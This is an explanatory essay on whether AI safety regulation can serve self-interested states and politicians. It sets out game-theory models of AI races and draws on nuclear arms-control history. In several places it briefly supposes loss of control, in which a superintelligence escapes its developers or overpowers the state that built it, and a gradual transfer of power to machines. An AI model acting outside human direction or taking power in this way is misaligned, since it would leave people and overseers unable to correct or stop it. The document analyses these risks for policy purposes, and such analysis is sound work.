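# Whether AI safety regulation can serve self-interested states and politicians

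## The question and the interests at stake

AI safety regulation means the binding or agreed limits that governments place on how companies and state bodies build, test, distribute and use artificial intelligence. It includes domestic laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, and proposed agreements between the United States and China. Much of it concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It aims to prevent harms ranging from fraud and cyberattacks to loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and its developers cannot stop or correct it.

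People who favour AI safety regulation often present it as a duty to the public or to humanity, but whether governments adopt it may depend on narrower motives. A self-interested state seeks its own survival, prosperity and power, and values the welfare of other countries only as it affects these. A self-interested politician seeks re-election, money, power or reputation. No real government fits either description exactly, but assuming self-interest is a demanding test, because a rule that would appeal even to such actors does not depend on goodwill.

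### The racing objection

Many people think that no serious safety rule can pass this test. A company that must examine a model before release, or wait for a licence, will usually ship later than a company without those requirements. If AI brings economic and military power, a country that regulates it loses ground to countries that don't. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argued that other nations would use any new limits on the American industry to catch up or even race ahead. They also argued that illiberal governments would break an agreement, because states cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake. Cheating would also be hard to detect. Inspectors of a nuclear programme can look for scarce or bulky components, but inspectors of an AI developer would probably need deep access to its models, data and code, which few governments or companies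 would grant.

McBride and Thierer also think that fears about AI are overblown, but the objection does not depend on that premise. Even if a government is convinced that a race could end in catastrophe, restraint leaves the danger in place and adds a strategic defeat if its rival will build the dangerous system anyway. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) rejects this reasoning but describes it in the same terms, with racing as the better choice whatever the rival does, even when both sides accept that it could end in disaster.

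Smaller countries have less hope of winning an AI race and worry more that companies will leave. *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, a Just Security essay written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, described most states as warier of regulating too much than too little. It noted that no major jurisdiction had banned research into general AI, in part because a ban might push the work elsewhere.

### What a government could gain

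Against these costs stand several benefits that a government could want for itself.

A state's most direct interest in AI safety regulation is protection from its own accidents. A faulty system is likely to do much of its damage in the country that built it and relies on it most. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) extend this point to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people in almost all intellectual work. They argue that if such a system could overpower any rival's armed forces, as advocates of a race assume, it could also overpower the state that developed it, should that state lose control. They take no position on how likely this is. They argue that the more decisive the military advantage a system would give, the worse an accident would be, and that a race makes an accident more likely by drawing money and people away from research on control. They add that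 a nuclear-armed rival might attack data centres or chip factories before the leading state could finish building the system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war.

A powerful state also has reason to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and weaker rivals. Its advantage rests partly on weapons that few others can afford. A model that helps a small group design a pathogen or break into a power grid weakens that advantage, and copying a model costs far less than training one. Limits on what developers may release can therefore protect the state's advantage.

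Two of the possible benefits are economic. First, customers buy more of a product they trust, and a credible public standard may persuade hospitals or banks to use an AI product sooner when they cannot judge its safety themselves. Second, a common rule can impose the same regulatory costs on all competitors. A company that already pays for testing gains when its rivals must pay too, and a country with strict rules gains when other countries adopt them. Just Security suggested that the largest AI companies asked for regulation partly in the hope of raising their competitors' costs.

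Regulation may win politicians credit with voters and protect them from blame. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The poll was run by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition and employs two of the paper's authors, though Roussel and colleagues report that a Reuters/Ipsos survey supports the result. Agreeing with a pollster is easy, however, and the figure does not show that the issue changes votes. Avoiding blame may be the stronger motive. After an accident, a minister can point to the company that failed the required tests, but not if the minister had abolished those tests.

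### Where the politician and the state part ways

The interests of a state and of the people who run it can diverge, often because of timing. A government two years from an election might consider requiring AI developers to test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon. The companies would complain of delay at once, and some of their owners might start funding the opposition. The requirement might prevent an attack perhaps six years later, under another government, but voters would not notice an attack that never happened. If the risk is large enough, the requirement is in the state's interest, but a politician who needs to win the next election still has reason to oppose it.

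The interests can also diverge in the other direction, since a popular rule may win its sponsor votes and do nothing for national security. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, thinks that politicians are usually drawn towards too little regulation, because they benefit from simple stories and a race against a named opponent is simpler than a vulnerability that both sides share. But politicians have one private reason to be cautious about the most powerful systems. Katzke and Futerman point out that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the same country, including elected officials outside the project.

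### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, makes the disagreement about racing more precise. In a simple example, two rival states, A and B, can each restrain their AI developers or let them race. Each cell shows illustrative payoffs, first to A and then to B.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
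| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 3 by doing the same and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by showing restraint and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the racing objection amounts to the claim that AI safety is one.

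The table leaves out accidents. Suppose that a race by either state risks disaster for both, and that the expected damage to each is 3. Subtracting 3 from every payoff where at least one state races produces a different game.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

A now does best by restraining if B restrains (a payoff of 3 rather than 2) and by racing if B races (−2 rather than −3). This is a trust game, also known as a stag hunt or an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. With these payoffs, A should restrain if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to restrain.

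The payoffs in the second table don't depend on A caring about B. A gains 2 by racing alone in the first table, so any expected damage above 2 makes restraint the best reply to restraint. The change also matters for verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. In a trust game, good verification can be enough by itself, because a state that knows its rival is holding back doesn't want to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, the state would still want to cheat, so the agreement also needs a penalty.

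Katzke and Futerman hold that a race to superintelligence resembles the trust game. Even if they are right, part of the racing objection still holds. When B races, A faces the risk of disaster whatever it does, so it races too. The payoffs also depend on what each government believes. If A fears an accident and B does not, B still has the preferences in the first table, and A will race because it expects B to. Formal models of the AI race also include unequal rivals and technical uncertainty, and they produce racing under some conditions and restraint under others.

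### Safety as a global public good

In the second table, a state that restrains itself also protects its rival. Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can stop others from using it. A stable climate and the eradication of a disease are global examples. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that parts of AI safety fit this description. If a testing method prevents a disaster that would have crossed borders, countries that paid nothing for it also benefit.

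States are often less likely to provide a good when it is public. Suppose a safety measure costs 10 and brings a benefit of 4 to each of five countries. The total benefit is 20, but a country that pays for the measure alone loses 6. Each country therefore has reason to wait for another to act, which economists call free-riding, and the measure may never be adopted.

The exception is when one large country would gain 12 from the same measure. It will then pay the whole cost for its own sake, and the others will benefit too. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson called actors in this position a "privileged group". Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers may be in this position with AI, setting standards that mainly serve themselves, but warn that powers acting without coordination could still provoke each other into racing.

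How much one country can achieve alone also depends on the kind of safety. A breakthrough in making models reliable needs only one successful laboratory, and a rich state might fund it alone. Keeping dangerous models out of circulation is more like controlling an epidemic, where the least careful country sets the level of protection for everyone. Many advances in safety also make models more capable, so a state may hesitate to share them with a competitor.

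### Abiri's case for regulation and Leicht's doubts about treaties

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, asks whether deregulation improves national security. He argues that the case for racing depends on three assumptions: that a lead in AI lasts, that safety rules slow developers considerably, and that being first adds more to security than hasty deployment takes away.

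Abiri cites the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models against the first assumption. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. This evidence can support either side. If a lead is worth only a few months, giving it up loses little, but a rule that causes a few months' delay may be enough to lose it. His evidence on the second assumption comes largely from outside AI. He cites a survey about digital assets, which showed that investors want clear regulation, and a British scheme that helped supervised financial technology start-ups to raise money. He grants that bad rules can be expensive, and puts the added cost of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010, at over 50 billion dollars a year.

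Abiri answers the third assumption by describing the dangers over three periods. In the near term, about a year, he points to disinformation and cyberattacks. Defences against fake images and video include labels that record where a file came from, duties on platforms to disclose how they promote content, and liability for foreseeable harm. Few companies will pay for these measures unless a law requires it, because they have little commercial reason to. In the medium term, one to three years, AI could give more people the expertise to make biological weapons. Abiri wants governments to screen orders for synthetic DNA and to have models tested before release, since nobody can recall a model once its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, are public. In the long term, he fears that competing states will deploy AI as capable as people before anyone can control it, and that they will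 have no chance to correct the mistake.

The near-term argument appeals most to self-interest, because a country that regulates its own platforms gains some protection even if no other country follows. Screening at home gives less protection against a pathogen made abroad with a foreign model. The long-term argument depends on rivals holding back too, so the trust game applies again.

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht doubts that the United States will bargain for such restraint. He argues that Washington needs little from other countries on AI, because it could use its own federal or state institutions to change how American companies build or release models. He describes it as unwilling to make "even relatively minor concessions" to allies in return for marginal help with its wider agenda, a judgement about American foreign policy in general that he applies to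 AI. Verification makes a bargain even less attractive, since it could expose closely guarded models to outsiders.

Leicht's argument mostly does not challenge Abiri's case for domestic rules. It questions whether governments that want safety at home will make concessions for an international agreement. Leicht expects them to do so only after events have changed what they want. He cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which the powers signed once Britain could no longer afford the naval race and the United States had little need for more ships. A severe cyberattack, or the spread of powerful AI to rogue actors, might have a similar effect. His essay appears to date from 2025, so the 2026 agreements between Washington and Beijing are a later test of his argument.

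### Five questions to ask of a safety rule

Whether a rule serves the government that adopts it depends on the technology, the rival and domestic politics. Five questions separate these influences, for nuclear weapons or bank capital as much as for AI.

1. **Does the regulating state itself suffer if the technology fails?** The larger the expected damage at home, the less the state needs to care about anyone else in order to want the rule.
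2. **What does the rule cost it?** A state that gives up something it hardly needs can afford to act alone. One that gives up a source of power will want something in return.
3. **Does a rival gain by staying out?** The racing objection is strongest where an outsider could turn the regulating state's restraint into a lasting lead, and weakest where the outsider gains little or pays a price for its absence.
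4. **Can the parties see breaches?** If they cannot, each must act on its suspicions, and even states that prefer mutual restraint may end up racing.
5. **Who at home gains or loses?** Companies, voters and office-holders feel the effects at different times, so politicians may reject a rule that benefits the state or pass one that does not.

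## Game models of when a state gains by pausing

In the second payoff table above, an expected damage of 3 turned a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game, but that number was only an illustration. Roussel and colleagues built a model to calculate explicit thresholds for how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would have to be before a purely self-interested state would rather pause than race. Their paper is a preprint from May 2026 and has not been peer reviewed.

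### The payoffs

Two states compete to develop superintelligence. Each decides once whether to race or pause, and the contest ends when one succeeds. Five quantities determine which choice is better.

| Symbol | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | Capability gap: the leader's advantage over the laggard in computing power, research and wealth | 0 at parity, with no upper limit |
| W | Winner's advantage: how much worse off the loser is than the winner if no disaster occurs | 0 (no difference) to 1 (winner takes all) |
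| C | Cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence to each state | On a scale where a safe win is worth 1 |
| σ | Technological uncertainty | Near 0, the more capable state is sure to win; higher values leave more to luck |
| s | Safety level: the chance that the winner keeps control of its system | 1 for a state that pauses, 0.85 for one that races |

If the winner keeps control of its system, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W. If the winner loses control, both states get −C. When W = 1, defeat is worth 0, so a C of 2 means that disaster is twice as far below defeat as victory is above it.

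A state's expected payoff is:

p × [s₁ − (1 − s₁) × C] + (1 − p) × [s₂ × (1 − W) − (1 − s₂) × C]

Here p is the state's own chance of winning, s₁ is its safety level and s₂ is its rival's. The first half of the formula covers the cases in which the state wins, and the second half covers those in which it loses, when its fate depends on s₂.

Racing increases speed but reduces safety. If both states race or both pause, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 50 per cent when they are equally capable. A state that races while its rival pauses gives up 0.15 of safety and gains a head start equivalent to 0.15 of extra capability.

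### Two equal states

Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes all (W = 1) and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and neither risks disaster.

If one state races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or 81.8 per cent. It keeps control in 85 per cent of those cases, so its chance of a safe win is 69.5 per cent and the chance of disaster is 12.3 per cent. Compared with a mutual pause, racing raises the chance of a safe win by 19.5 percentage points and the chance of disaster by 12.3 points. Racing is worthwhile only if C is below 19.5 ÷ 12.3, or about 1.6. Above that value, a state that expects its rival to pause will pause too.

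Pausing is much less attractive when the rival races. If both states race, each has a 42.5 per cent chance of a safe win, and the chance of disaster is 15 per cent. If one pauses, its chance of a safe win falls to 18.2 per cent. The chance of disaster falls only to 12.3 per cent, because the rival is now more likely to win and is still cutting corners. Pausing lowers the state's chance of a safe win by 24.3 percentage points and the chance of disaster by 2.74 points, so it makes sense only if C is at least 8.9.

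Both thresholds follow from general formulas. Let B stand for (1 − s)/σ, and let r be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state then does best to pause under these conditions:

- If its rival pauses: C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × r − 1
- If its rival races: C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × r − 1

With the numbers above, B is 1.5 and r is 0.5. The first formula becomes 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.59, and the second becomes 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1 = 8.86.

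Below 1.59, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma and both race. Between 1.59 and 8.86, they are in a trust game. Above 8.86, each state pauses even without assurance that the other will.

Greater uncertainty lowers both thresholds. With σ at 0.2, B falls to 0.75, and racing alone raises a state's chance of winning only to 67.9 per cent. The thresholds become 6.67 × 0.528 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.76 and 5.67 × 1.117 × 0.5 − 1 = 2.16. Each state would now pause on its own if the gap between defeat and disaster were a little over twice the gap between victory and defeat. A smaller prize has a similar effect. If the loser still receives 30 per cent of what the winner gets (W = 0.7) and σ is 0.1, the thresholds are 0.81 and 5.91.

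In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, σ measures how much luck decides the winner. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100 per cent, so one of them always builds it. A government that doubts whether anyone can build superintelligence may have further reasons not to race, but the thresholds do not include them.

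### A leader and a laggard

The states' interests diverge once one is ahead. If the gap and σ are both 0.1 and the two states make the same choice, the leader wins 73.1 per cent of the time and the laggard 26.9 per cent. The value of r is therefore 0.269 for the leader and 0.731 for the laggard.

| Case (W = 1) | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
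| Equal states, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Leader, gap 0.1, σ = 0.1 | 0.39 | 4.31 |
| Laggard, gap 0.1, σ = 0.1 | 2.79 | 13.42 |

The leader joins a mutual pause once C reaches 0.39, because it will probably win anyway and has little to gain from haste. The laggard joins only once C reaches 2.79. Racing against a paused leader raises the laggard's chance of a safe win from 26.9 to 52.9 per cent, whereas a mutual pause would probably just delay its loss. When C is between 0.39 and 2.79, the leader would accept a mutual pause but races because it knows that the laggard will race.

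In this example, the gap between the states makes a pause harder to start, but a smaller fear of disaster is enough to guarantee one. Once C passes 4.31, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard's best reply is to pause as well. Two equal states are certain to pause only once C passes 8.86.

Roussel and colleagues sort these possibilities into four worlds. In Preemption, both states race, and in Safe Harmony, both pause. The third world, Trust, is the trust game. The fourth, Subversion, arises only when the states are unequal. The leader is so likely to win and so afraid of disaster that it pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard takes advantage by racing. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, this requires a gap of more than about 0.13. At a gap of 0.2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does once C reaches 1.35, but the laggard keeps racing until C reaches 3.56.

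A leader that wants a pause may therefore have to offer the laggard something. Suppose it could credibly promise 30 per cent of the benefits to whoever loses. With a gap of 0.1, W falls to 0.7 and the laggard's threshold for joining a pause drops from 2.79 to 1.65. The leader would make this concession for its own safety. But the promise falls due only after one state has won, when the winner may have no reason to keep it.

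*The IAEA Solution*, a separate model of technology races, avoids part of this difficulty by having the leader compensate the laggard during the race. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards for being first are high, it prevents a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is moderately hostile, or not very capable, deploys a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. If the laggard is highly hostile, however, a larger gap increases the danger.

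### How much the thresholds can support

The term "pause" is misleading here, because when both states in the model pause, one of them still develops superintelligence safely and wins the prize. When the states are equal, each values the mutual pause at 0.5 because it has an even chance of winning. Neither state would win the prize under a lasting ban, so the results support development with maximum safety more than they support a ban.

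A ban would also be more tempting to break. A state that built superintelligence while its rival had stopped altogether would be certain to win, rather than 81.8 per cent likely. If it valued a world without superintelligence at 0.5, it would keep to the ban only when 0.5 exceeded 0.85 − 0.15C, which requires a C of at least 2.3 instead of 1.6. The threshold would be higher for a state that valued such a world less.

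The 15 per cent risk is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues chose after looking at surveys of AI researchers, in which median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In an older survey, respondents put the combined chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. None of these figures isolates the danger that a race would add to AI development, which is the quantity used in the model.

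The threshold depends heavily on the assumed risk of racing. If racing gave the same head start but carried a 5 per cent risk, an equal state would join a mutual pause only if C were at least about 6.8. In the model, pausing removes the risk completely. If careful development still failed 5 per cent of the time and the racing risk were 15 per cent, the threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 2.7.

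Some people who favour speed would dispute even that much benefit from caution. They argue that researchers may learn to control advanced AI mainly by studying and using it, so a slower pace would delay safety research too. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports this argument but rejects their conclusion. If the argument is right, a pause improves safety less than the model assumes. But a state that stops at a given level of capability could still study the systems it already has, and it would have less time to do so in a race.

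A government's behaviour depends on what it believes C to be. Suppose σ is 0.1 and there are two equal states, one of which believes C is 5 and the other 1. The second will race whatever the first does. The first would join a pause, but it would need to believe C was at least 8.9 to pause alone, so it races too. If σ is 0.2, the same beliefs lead both states to pause, because the first now pauses whatever the second does, and the second then prefers to pause as well.

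Roussel and colleagues think that governments' estimates of C are rising. They point to the open letters of 2023, President Biden's executive order of October that year, which required developers to share safety test results, and the AI safety institutes that several countries set up afterwards. This is evidence that governments took the subject seriously, but weaker evidence that any of them considered disaster bad enough to give up a lead to avoid it. Testing and reporting require much less sacrifice than a pause. Roussel and colleagues grant that there currently appears to be little room for a moratorium.

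The model also treats each state as a single actor, although politicians facing an election may act on a C well below their country's. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the model omits other competitors and any policy between racing and a full pause. They suspect that one such policy, continuing development with more safety work, would be rational under some conditions.

### Why earlier models produced a race

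The model builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which reached a more pessimistic result. In the earlier model, any number of teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and an upper limit μ, and chooses a level of precaution from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its level of precaution. The team with the highest score always wins, and its level of precaution determines the chance that its AI is safe.

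The decisive assumption is that losing to another team is worth 1 minus the "enmity" between them, where a safe win is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. Enmity plays the same role as W. At full enmity, a team would be no worse off in a disaster than if its rival won, so C in the newer model's terms is zero. A team that expects to lose then has nothing to lose by taking risks, and because teams can choose any level of precaution, each can respond to the others by reducing its own slightly further.

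Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of capabilities makes the risk of disaster worse. Their formulas give an example for two teams with full enmity and μ = 2, meaning that capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution. If neither team knows even its own capability, both take full precautions and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own, the risk is 33 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak takes chances. If each knows both, the risk is 42 per cent, because two teams that know they are close skip precautions to get ahead. Adding a third team when none knows any team's capability raises the risk from zero to 33 per cent.

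In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) still value a disaster at 0, but the strongest competitor is no longer certain to win. They call the importance of a small lead "decisiveness". This is the inverse of σ, so the two values of σ in the worked example correspond to a decisiveness of 10 and 5. They too found that races usually become more dangerous as decisiveness increases.

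The result about information is more mixed. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy when decisiveness is high and the rivals are hostile. At lower decisiveness it is safer, because states that discover a wide gap in capabilities compete less hard. In the plotted case, with enmity at 0.9, the switch came at a decisiveness of 6.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds by 1959. The United States believed it was behind and rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Their example of the danger of openness is Sputnik, which showed publicly that the two countries were close.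 President Eisenhower then gave new priority to an American programme that he had allowed to drift. Both cases fit the theory, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, and they concede that decisiveness is hard to quantify.

These findings complicate the case for openness between rivals. An inspection that confirms a rival's restraint may also show how advanced the rival is, and two states that learn they are nearly level may be more tempted to race. Ideally, an agreement would let each side check the other's conduct without learning much about the other's capabilities.

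Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's tests, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. These races become more dangerous as overall safety depends more on the eventual loser, because each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival. Roussel and colleagues leave out this risk because their model ends the contest at the first success. If a defeated state continued its own superintelligence project, the mutual pause in their model would be less safe than it looks.

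### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game?

More recent authors disagree about which game a race resembles, and much of the disagreement comes from the values they assign to a few quantities. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, leaves these values open. It models two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country follows either a baseline strategy or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk.

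The first country to succeed receives A and the other receives B. If either has accelerated, both lose c. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) on average, before subtracting c. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than c, and a trust game if it is less. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2, so the countries can sustain mutual restraint only if c is above 2.

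For equal states, this is the same condition that Roussel and colleagues derive for joining a mutual pause, written in different units. The models differ when the rival races. Abraham and colleagues assume that one reckless country is enough to impose the whole cost, so a country that holds back alone gains no safety and should always accelerate if its rival does. In the newer model, a state that pauses alone still has a small chance of winning and would then build a safe system, so a sufficiently frightened state pauses even without an agreement. The RAND assumption fits better if a single careless project would endanger everyone even if it came second.

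Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds, with AGI arriving in any round with a fixed probability. Countries earn ordinary returns from AI while they wait. If careful development brings better returns than rushing, the difference can outweigh the temptation to grab the lead, especially when AGI is probably far off. Suppose that accelerating alone would bring a country a net gain of 1 if AGI arrived in the current round. With a 50 per cent chance of arrival in each round, the returns from careful development must exceed those from rushing by more than 1 per round for restraint to hold. With a 10 per cent chance, a difference of about 0.11 is enough. Countries can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does so once, but the threat works only if they can detect the breach. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*,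 Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* argues, in the terms used here, that W is close to 1 and C is very large. It also counts the risk of a preventive attack by a rival, which the threshold model omits. It argues that a state could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, if it could keep the project secret, or if its rivals thought they could win the race. In the last case, the race would be close and the state could not count on winning.

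Not all of Katzke and Futerman's premises favour restraint, however. They hold that superintelligence would be decisive only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, since rivals could otherwise keep up. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states which expect fast progress will also believe that small leads decide the race, and this belief raises the thresholds for pausing. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion holds if the fear of war and loss of control grows faster than the temptation to win. They give reasons to expect this but do not measure the fear or the temptation.

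Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing could lead to catastrophe in several largely independent ways, including war, misuse of AI that works as intended, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. They also doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others, which amounts to a lower W. A reader who rejects one of these routes to catastrophe can still accept the rest, so their case depends less on loss of control than the threshold model does.

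They concede that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a state can influence what its opponent does. How confident a state needs to be that its rival will pause depends on C. For two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the payoff formula implies that a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79 per cent likely to pause when C is 2, 48 per cent when C is 3, and 20 per cent when C is 5. A government that greatly fears an accident can therefore accept a much less reliable agreement than a government that is only mildly worried.

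## Nuclear weapons from the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States had atomic bombs in 1946 and the Soviet Union had none, so the two were a leader and a laggard like those in the model above. Their first attempt to agree on a safety rule for nuclear weapons, the Baruch Plan, failed within a year. In 1963 they agreed to stop testing the weapons in the atmosphere, and in 1968 they sponsored a treaty to keep other countries from building them. Both governments acted largely out of self-interest throughout, so goodwill cannot explain why the later attempts succeeded.

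### The Baruch Plan

American officials had a selfish reason to want international control, because their nuclear monopoly would not last. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. In early 1946 a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted a plan for the State Department. They assumed that inspectors alone could not prevent cheating, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that none would gain much by seizing those on its own soil if the arrangement collapsed.

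President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the proposed authority but added severe penalties for violators, and he insisted that no great power should be able to veto them. His June 1946 speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), also set out an order of steps. One of the authority's earliest tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium. Governments would then put a system of controls and punishments into operation. The United States would only then stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share what it knew about producing atomic energy.

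This sequence favoured the United States. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits while the Americans still had their bombs and factories. If the United States then declared the controls inadequate, it could withdraw with its monopoly intact and better intelligence about its rival. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made the same criticism at the time. He argued that the Soviet Union had two bargaining assets, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to continue.

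Baruch did offer the Soviet Union a share of the benefits, including help with peaceful atomic energy, but the most valuable part would come last, and only once the United States was satisfied with the controls. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan that reversed the order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, each would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. That would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

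A fairer order would probably not have saved the plan. The historian David Holloway examines cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Molotov publicly condemned the plan as a way to keep the American monopoly. In November 1946 Stalin approved a Soviet call for permanent international inspection, after one of his delegation's scientific advisers complained that Moscow appeared to oppose verification altogether. But in August 1945 he had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up.

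Neither side feared an arms race enough to make large concessions. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Stalin seemed unafraid of the bomb's destructive effects and expected to catch up. Most American policymakers expected to stay ahead for years. In 1948, a year before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile.

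Zaidi and Dafoe also describe a conflict between verification and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet weaknesses to a hostile power with atomic bombs. In December 1946 the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

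### Fallout and the fear of new nuclear powers

The test ban began with concern about fallout, which harmed the nuclear states' own people as well as others. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. In 1954 fallout from an American test about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and radiation contributed to one crew member's death. The US Atomic Energy Commission denied that testing damaged health, but its own studies raised concerns about radioactive strontium in food. A government study completed in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

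President Eisenhower was at least as worried about his country's reputation. He told his National Security Council in 1954 that a pause in testing would put the Russians in a difficult position. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he complained. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, and Eisenhower was reluctant to overrule them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union observed a moratorium from late 1958, but it collapsed when Khrushchev resumed testing in September 1961.

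President Kennedy also wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Only four countries had tested them by 1961, but he feared that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. China worried him most. His advisers hoped that a ban would put pressure on Beijing to stop its programme, or at least isolate it if it continued. They even considered joint military action with the Soviet Union against the Chinese programme, though Khrushchev did not respond when Kennedy's envoy raised the subject.

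The Soviet Union had similar fears about West Germany. It also objected to an American proposal for a nuclear fleet that European allies would share. The US government saw the fleet as a way to stop West Germany from wanting its own bomb. In August 1962 the US Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, told the Soviet ambassador that the two countries disagreed about which new nuclear powers would be most dangerous but would both be better off with none. The later treaty rested on this shared interest, which did not depend on trust between the two governments.

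### Seven inspections or three

The United States first sought a ban on all tests, including those underground. *Comprehensive Test Ban* (LBJ Presidential Library, 2025), a declassified history by the American arms control agency, attributes the difficulty of this to the limits of seismographs. These could record a distant tremor, but American officials believed that the instruments often could not distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. The officials wanted inspectors to visit some of the suspicious sites, but the Soviet government replied that each country's own instruments were enough.

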